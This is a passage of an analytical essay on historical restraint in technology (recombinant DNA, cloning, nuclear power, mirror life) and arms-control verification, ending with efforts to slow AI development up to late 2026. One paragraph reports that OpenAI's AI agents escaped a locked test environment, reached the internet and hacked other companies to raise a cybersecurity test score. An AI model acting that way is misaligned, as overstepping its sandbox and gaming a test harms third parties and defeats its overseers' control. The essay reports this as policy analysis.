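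The restraint ended mainly because the danger turned out to be small. The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the revised guidelines shifted the burden of proof towards those who wanted special precautions. Twenty years after the conference, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. The episode shows that scientists will stop for several months on suspicion alone. If the danger had been real, they might have had to hold out for decades despite the prospect of selling insulin, and nobody knows whether they would have done so.

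### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Some infertile couples and a few fertility doctors wanted to try it with humans. Governments and medical bodies opposed this, and the public found it disgusting. Thirty years later, no credible report of a cloned child has appeared. Grace finds it striking that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though they have no explicit agreement about it and she thinks it would make them more competitive.

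People have probably given up little by not cloning humans. Most people who want children can have them in other ways, and most attempts to clone animals fail. A doctor who declined to try human cloning gave up a chance at a scientific first but also avoided a high risk of dead or damaged babies.

Heritable editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, offers more, because it could eventually remove inherited diseases from a family or make people healthier than any natural genes allow. Scientists opposed it long before they could do it well. In 1995 Berg and Singer reported that many scientists thought nobody should consider it without indisputable medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. After the editing tool CRISPR made the work much easier, scientists published a call for a ban on some uses and then held a large conference. *Trust in Science* points out that scientists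 followed the same sequence in the 1970s.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other laboratories didn't rush to copy him, so in that sense the norm against editing embryos for reproduction survived.

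By the standards of medical ethics, that is a good record, since many laboratories could have done what He Jiankui did and he was a rare exception. But even one exception can be too many, as with the unilateralist's curse. His breach affected a handful of children, but one involving superintelligence could affect everyone.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the case with the most money at stake over the longest time. Utilities and governments wanted it, and it spread quickly from the 1950s. Local protests then grew into national movements. In 1964 a utility gave up its plan for a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its plants in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster.

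AI Impacts estimates that the countries that held back from nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. In the United States, regulation had the effect of a ban. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Until about 1970, construction costs had fallen by a steady fraction with each doubling of total capacity. When the industry built fewer plants, it learned less, so nuclear power stayed expensive and utilities had another reason not to build. No American plant begun after 1978 produced electricity until 2023.

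Opponents of nuclear power overcame a large industry, and nobody needed a police state to enforce the result. But they succeeded only in some countries, so Italy stopped building plants while France continued. For someone worried about accidents or waste, that is still a partial success, since half as many plants means roughly half the risk. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different because a single powerful system could endanger everyone. If so, holding back AI in only some countries, as happened with nuclear power, would not be enough.

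Nuclear power may also be a case of people holding back from the wrong thing. AI Impacts considers public support for the current safety regime gravely mistaken, and air pollution from the coal plants that often ran in place of reactors has killed many people. The recombinant DNA scientists also overestimated the danger of their work. Humans hold back from what frightens them, so a species that often restrains itself might still fail to hold back from superintelligence if it looked friendly.

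### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms that mirror each other. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, but the idea once excited biologists. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how George Church and Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms could support a separate industrial biology that ordinary life could not infect or degrade.

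In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might have no natural predators and that immune systems might not work against them. They argued that nobody should create mirror life unless new data dispelled these concerns. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, they also set up a fund to continue the discussion, and Japanese researchers held a symposium on regulating the field. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, the British government convened experts, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester.

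The warning persuaded much of the field, but rules have been slow to follow. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported in June that some scientists were pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. A month later the journalist Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing it was proving harder than expected. In November Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, wrote that mirror life still didn't exist, that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years, and that policy discussions were only beginning.

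It is hard to decide which research to restrict, because work on individual mirror molecules could lead to useful medicines and also bring scientists closer to a living mirror cell. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of an American biosecurity advisory board, draws on earlier disputes over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Well-informed people often disagreed in those disputes, because weighing risks against benefits depends on values as well as facts. People also can't test the worst fear safely. The experts who met in Britain noted that they would not understand many of the risks unless somebody made mirror life.

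Scientists noticed this danger unusually early, at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to create it. That also means it isn't yet a clear case of restraint, because most of the field has so far only promised to hold back later. The test will come when the last steps are cheap and a company or an ambitious laboratory sees a benefit in taking them.

### From cases to a rate

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can profit from, but it is much harder to estimate from them how often people hold back. That requires counting both the times people held back and all the times they could have. Maas searched for cases of restraint, and AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Those are sensible ways to learn how restraint works, but neither project sampled tempting technologies at random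 and checked how many of them people built.

Any count of the technologies that humans chose not to build could be too high or too low. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* that people undercount restraint. The weapons that states built are well known, but those they rejected get little mention in the historical record or none at all. People who later learn of an abandoned project often assume that it could never have worked, and that its owners would have raced to finish it if they had thought it could. They may therefore mistake a choice to stop for a technical failure.

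People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of thinking a technology was resisted when it was only worse than its rival. Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, a reader of the essay, finds this deeply implausible. He thinks electric cars more likely declined because batteries could not compete with petrol engines until recently, and notes that average battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. If he is right, drivers chose petrol cars because they were better, not because they were resisting a good technology.

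Many other entries on the list may be like the electric car. Maas lists cost among the reasons governments gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, and he accepts that in some cases people stopped because they thought a technology would not work. Cost and choice can also be hard to separate. Nuclear power is uncompetitive in many places partly because opponents kept the industry from learning to build cheaply, and early drivers' tastes could have similarly held back battery research. Secret breaches also inflate the count of successful restraint. If the rumours about the rat insulin gene had never spread, the guidelines would have looked better kept than they were.

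A made-up example shows how much these corrections matter. Suppose people have gone ahead with 400 technologies that were both tempting and frightening. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine restraint, people would have held back 29% of the time. If only 40 of them involved giving up something valuable because it was dangerous, the rate would be 9%. If all 160 were genuine and there were two unrecorded cases for each, it would be 55%. If only 40 were genuine and there were two unrecorded cases for each, it would be 23%. The figure of 400 is invented too, and a different one would change all four rates.

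Even a reliable rate of restraint would not measure coordination if it counted every country or company that held back by itself. Of the four cases above, the 1974 pause was observed by nearly everyone who could do the experiments. Restraint on cloning and heritable editing has been almost as widespread, with one famous exception. Restraint on nuclear power was never nearly as widespread, and restraint on mirror life has not yet been tested.

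The cases aren't independent, either. Scientists worried about gene editing published a warning and then held a conference, as biologists had in the 1970s, and those worried about mirror life did much the same. Three of the four cases may therefore come from one tradition among biologists, which began with a few people around Berg. If Pollack had never heard about Mertz's experiment, all three might have gone differently.

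### Which cases resemble AI?

Restraint should be harder when a technology promises military power or profit, and when a cheat could hide. A rough sorting of the four cases looks like this:

| Case | Military value | Commercial value | Ease of hiding a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Possible, but not the main attraction | Large, but still years away in 1974 | High, in an ordinary laboratory |
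| Human cloning and heritable editing | Low | Modest so far | High until a child is born |
| Nuclear power | Low, apart from its links to weapons | High | Very low |
| Mirror life | Doubtful, since it could infect its owners | Speculative | Fairly high once the methods exist |

Advanced AI has very high military and commercial value, and its development is moderately hard to conceal. Large data centres are hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that an inspector may struggle to tell whether one is training an AI or updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognise.

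In commercial value, AI looks most like nuclear power, but its profits come sooner. A commenter on the post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find less support for strict rules than they did with reactors. Maas similarly argues in *Paths Untaken* that past restraint came more easily when a technology needed a long programme with no profitable stages along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions weak or absent for AI.

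Recombinant DNA is closer to AI in another way, since a small community of experts raised the alarm about their own work and had to keep to their rules as companies formed around them. But they stopped before there was an industry, while AI developers would have to stop with one already in place. The danger from mirror life is the most like the danger from AI, because a single release could harm the whole world, including whoever was responsible. It is also the case in which people have the least to gain by going ahead.

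Rival armies did not badly want any of the four technologies. At Asilomar's opening session, the biologist David Baltimore told participants to leave military uses out of the discussion. That was easier for them than it would be for governments that believe AI will decide the next war.

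## How often have rivals limited their weapons, and did the limits last?

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons their militaries wanted, including battleships and nuclear missiles. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven a decade, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones and limits that victors imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, as well as treaties between the superpowers.

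*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls arms control "exceedingly rare". It doesn't give a rate, which would require counting all the occasions when rivals could have made a deal and didn't. Nearly all states arm themselves nearly all the time, and in 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2% of everything it produced. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for much less money by agreeing to limit their weapons, and Coe and Vaynman ask why they hardly ever do.

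### What an inspector sees

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't fully explain why rivals fail to agree on arms limits, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to convince each side that the other is complying, but not so much that attacking becomes tempting. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

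In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon, and its rival could respond by attacking or by arming itself. To see how a deal can become impossible, suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 60 by building the weapon undetected and lose 20 if its rival caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 75%. Suppose also that the rival values peace at 30 more than an attack made without inside information, and that every 10 percentage points of detection reveal enough to make an attack worth 5 more. Once inspections catch 60% of cheats, attacking is as attractive as keeping the peace. Inspections must catch 75% of cheats to deter cheating but can't safely catch more than 60%, so no deal is possible. If inspections revealed less, so that every 10 points added only 3 to the value of an attack, any detection rate from 75% upwards would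 work.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections leaked no secrets, two rivals could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a side that cheats gains nothing from having signed, because its rival sees the weapon coming and reacts just as it would have without an agreement. Both sides also save the cost of racing. The enormous value of superintelligence would therefore not by itself rule out an agreement to slow down. A harder problem is what else inspectors would learn inside an AI laboratory.

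Coe and Vaynman test the model on three cases, starting with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Inspections strict enough to reassure the Americans might have got Saddam Hussein killed. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected his life, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. They had reason to worry, because he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

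The second case is the period between the world wars. In the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited their largest warships without any inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship that took years to build in an open dockyard. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspectors, and Britain refused them. The minister in charge of the Royal Navy feared inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's small stock of munitions. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

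The third case is the Cold War. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on their missile numbers. The Americans asked for inspectors and the Soviets refused, though American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972 the two sides could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and they signed SALT I without inspections. It limited launchers but not the missiles themselves, which satellites could not detect.

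Mobile missiles were harder to monitor, because satellites could lose track of them. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles. As a deal came closer, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* records that critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed more limited inspections. At a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a permitted one, the Americans installed a scanner at the gate. It measured the second stage of each missile that left, which was enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the design.

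These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very important races, but this share doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused. The INF talks also suggest that states can exaggerate the danger of inspections. Soviet political leaders dropped their objections after concluding that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

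### When rivals come to terms

In her book, Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to reach agreements despite all this when politics inside one of the states is unsettled, whether by a new leader, a change of cabinet or unrest in the streets. The other state can then no longer be sure that its old opinion of its rival still holds. In her account, uncertainty is greatest when a government sees a 50% chance that its rival would be strongly tempted to cheat, and low when it is 90% sure either way.

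Doubt about a rival leads to arms agreements in two ways. States that trusted each other may have relied on an informal understanding. When one of them becomes less predictable, they hedge by writing the understanding down and adding some light reporting. If states expected each other to cheat and so had no agreement, new doubt gives them a reason to risk one, but only with strict inspections. The INF Treaty came about in the second way. American officials couldn't tell whether Mikhail Gorbachev really differed from earlier Soviet leaders, and his advisers were trying to work out how the Iran–Contra scandal had affected Ronald Reagan.

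Vaynman (2014), in the dissertation that became *Enemies in Agreement*, tested the idea on agreements made between 1816 and 2007. After controlling for other causes of arms control, she found that public unrest and changes of leadership made an agreement more likely. How strictly the states verified an agreement depended on their past relations.

This suggests that hostile powers might be able to agree to slow AI without first becoming friends. But political change can end agreements too. Coe and Vaynman note that Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits after their politics changed in the 1930s. A slowdown lasting decades would have to survive many such changes.

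### Telling weapons from ordinary machines

Some technologies are much easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that this depends on two things. One is how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The other is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors looking at something that is everywhere will learn about everything around it. They sorted 24 technologies by these measures, splitting some into separate periods because they changed over time:

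| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships, aircraft and tanks: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

Nuclear technology shows why the second measure matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors on site can tell which it is doing. But governments could tolerate inspectors, because they would learn little about a country's tanks or fighter planes by visiting a nuclear plant.

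Satellites moved from the table's easiest category for arms control to its hardest. In the 1960s, American intelligence could readily tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a bomb, and in 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Later spacecraft had many more uses. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

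Missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets, as armies put theirs in silos while space agencies kept launching from well-known open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this explains why SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed, and that better satellites had little to do with it. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites. The disagreement matters for AI because rivals can invest in better sensors but have less control over whether dangerous AI will come to look different from harmless AI.

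Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI has the worst combination of traits for arms control. An inspector might have to read a system's code to tell whether it was for military use, and armies and businesses will both use the same kind of code widely. Any inspection thorough enough to catch a violation would therefore risk exposing other secrets. They conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable challenges.

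That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Only five of their cases fall in the worst corner, and one of those, modern biotechnology, has a treaty. They count it in favour of the theory because the treaty is so badly flawed. They also left out technologies that support weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI is arguably more like those than like drones. Nobody has limited these supporting technologies by treaty, but as Vaynman and Volpe point out, states would have gained little by doing so. States might gain a great deal from limiting a technology that could kill everyone.

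A slowdown would forbid anyone to build superintelligence for any purpose, so inspectors would not need to separate military AI from civilian AI. They would have to distinguish forbidden projects from permitted ones, which depends largely on how well they can check what large computers are doing. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but everyone would have had to do without tractors. A broad limit on AI would likewise be easier to check than a narrow one, but it would mean giving up more medicines, software and profits.

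By the second measure, AI still looks hard to limit, because an inspector searching a data centre for a forbidden project could also see other people's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how they use AI than whether they possess it, though they accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for drones, but losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody to respond.

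### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once to put an overwhelmingly powerful new technology under common control before most of them could build it. In early 1946 the United States had a handful of atomic bombs and no other country had any. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone would not stop countries from diverting uranium to weapons. It proposed that an international authority own or run all the dangerous stages of nuclear production, starting with the mines.

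The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that everyone ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange controls afterwards.

Each proposal would have protected the side that made it during the dangerous transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while America still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required America to disarm before it could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved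 nothing because the Soviets could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better plan might also have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and the Americans kept testing theirs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. The situation resembles what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the side that is behind prefers to keep racing even if the leader sincerely offers to stop.

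### Nine nuclear states

The bomb spread more slowly than many people expected after the Baruch Plan failed. In March 1963, when four countries had it, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six or seven in 1975, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. There are now nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s.

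The spread of nuclear weapons has also slowed. Five countries tested their first bomb in the nineteen years from 1945 to 1964. In the sixty-two years since, only five more have built one, counting South Africa. The most recent, North Korea, held its first test in 2006.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, while the other members promised not to build one and accepted inspections of their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe write that West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the officials also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly making a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

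It is hard to say how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was warning about what would happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the real numbers may be lower than his because those efforts worked, or because he was too gloomy. Bombs are also expensive, and many countries that could afford them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Some scholars whom Vaynman and Volpe cite think the superpowers colluded to set up the treaty and coerced other countries into joining. To the extent that they are right, the low count shows that strong states can restrain weaker ones, which is easier than restraining each other. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left.

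The two largest nuclear powers also restrained each other for a while. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025, though the end of the Cold War probably reduced the number more than any treaty did. Their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped during the covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

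A few days later, the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two sides weren't talking. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

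Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) explains that China, whose arsenal is much smaller, was still resisting a three-way treaty in mid-November. A few days later, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement does not commit any of them to a numerical limit.

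### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention goes further than the nuclear treaties, since it forbids every member to make biological weapons or stockpile them. President Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. It took effect in 1975 and provides for no routine inspections.

The Soviet Union responded by secretly expanding its programme. From the mid-1970s a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but began to grasp the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik,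 who headed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the ban took effect.

Some scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Americans had stopped, but they couldn't prove it without inspections. Even the discovery of the Soviet programme didn't persuade Washington to open its own laboratories. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its biodefence work.

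Biological weapons may be the hardest kind of weapon to police, because they are small and the work on them looks much like medical research. Large data centres are easier to find than fermenters. Still, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on a banned biological weapons programme for well over a decade while the United States was looking for signs of one.

### How much did the limits hold back?

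A selection of well-known limits shows how long they can last:

| Limit | In force | How rivals checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties | 1923–1936 | Spies and newspapers | Japan left and the naval race resumed |
| Outer Space Treaty | Since 1967 | Intelligence agencies | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | International inspectors | Still in force, though North Korea left |
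| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No routine checks | Still in force, after large-scale Soviet cheating |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Inspectors until 2001, and satellites | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Inspectors and satellites | Expired |

Five of the seven agreements lasted thirty years or more. The seven are among the most famous in the field, so they probably lasted longer than average, but they show that rivals can maintain limits for decades.

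Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that agreements are more durable than they look. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the treaty survived, and the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute was still unresolved. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead to a rush by other countries to build nuclear weapons.

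A pessimist can reply that states mostly gave up weapons they could do without, and that none of these agreements stopped a great power from obtaining the weapon it wanted most. Missile defences didn't work well in 1972, and a bomb in orbit had few advantages over one on a missile. The naval treaties limited battleships while spending on other arms continued.

For a slowdown, the pessimist's case is stronger on cheating than on duration. The treaties survived violations because one radar, or a few extra missiles, made little difference between powers that had thousands of warheads each. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that monitoring can be looser when a country may keep a hundred warheads than when it may keep none. A slowdown is a limit of zero, so a single successful cheat could undo it. But it would not need to last forever. If the safety work took thirty years, a limit as durable as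 the INF Treaty would last just long enough, provided nobody broke it in the meantime.

Most arms treaties cap weapons that armies already have. When navies agreed to limit battleships in 1922, admirals knew what the ships could do and could count the ones they were giving up. An AI slowdown has to stop something nobody has built, so the parties would have to agree on where the danger begins without having seen it. In other ways their task is easier, because nobody has a stockpile to hide or a fleet to scrap. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept more than 180 countries that never had nuclear weapons from building them.

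But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their bombs, and they had good reason to want no one else to have them. An AI slowdown would have to start with the leaders, since they are closest to superintelligence. The Baruch Plan would have required the leader to give up a decisive weapon and its rivals to give up the chance of getting one, and it never came into force.

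## What has the human attempt to slow AI shown so far?

The human attempt to slow AI is the only one anyone can observe, and it is less than four years old. By December 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies had publicly backed some kind of slowdown and the American and Chinese governments were discussing the risks, but nobody had yet agreed to limit development.

The first large appeal came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

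No laboratory paused, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company that same month. The letter could not compel anyone, and a six-month pause would have given researchers very little time to learn how to control superintelligence. But the letter led governments to discuss the danger. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

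### Builders who ask for a limit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made an earlier promise of this kind. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

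A pause by Anthropic alone would not have been a coordinated slowdown, and its rivals might have overtaken it. Its decision matches the stag hunt, in which a builder that fears the danger still keeps building if it expects the others to. It also shows that a builder may not keep a promise to stop alone once stopping would be expensive.

Five months later a different company, OpenAI, did stop for a while. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society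 had time to prepare. OpenAI was releasing stronger models again by the autumn.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Senior executives had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

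The signers wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expects that "at some point in the future" AI may advance so fast that the world will need to pace it. Asking for the tools first is reasonable because verification takes years to develop and is of little use if it arrives after the danger, but a company can support that request without giving anything up.

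In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. Leaders who would each hold back if the others did are in a stag hunt, which is much easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma described in the Axios headline. Their statements can't show which game they are in, because a company would ask for a common limit whether it sincerely wanted one or mainly wanted its rivals to slow down. The difference would become visible only once the companies had a real limit to accept or refuse.

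Amodei was more specific in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law requiring frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block training that looked too risky. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

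The waiting period is the only part of the plan with a definite length, so one can estimate the delay it would cause. If five more generations of models separate the present ones from superintelligence, five waits of 60 to 90 days would add ten to fifteen months, or less if the companies found other useful work while they waited. That would be enough only if the safety work were already nearly finished. The power to block training could delay AI for much longer, but only if a government was willing to use it against its own most valuable companies. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

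David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write the rules for its own benefit. That suspicion is hard to dispel even if Amodei is sincere, since strict rules tend to cost small competitors more than large ones. His dismissal also suggests that people with influence over American policy disagree about the danger, and players in a stag hunt have to agree about the danger before they will hold back.

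On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is the closest of the industry's own proposals to a coordinated slowdown, because each limit would last until the safety work was done, however long that took, whereas Amodei's waiting period would end on schedule even if nobody had learned anything from it.

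A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure means a better model. Companies could agree not to go below a certain figure until they had met the conditions for it.

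Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Practice can make a model much better at long projects without making it any better at predicting text. The naval treaties similarly left governments free to spend on other arms.

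Kaplan's objections are serious, but they concern how to set a limit, not whether to have one. Two fierce competitors have also begun publishing comparable figures about their models, which is encouraging because any verified agreement would have to start with something like that. So far they have done it voluntarily, and either could stop.

### What the American government requires

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the title doesn't imply that the accord covers only AI far beyond human ability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,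 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

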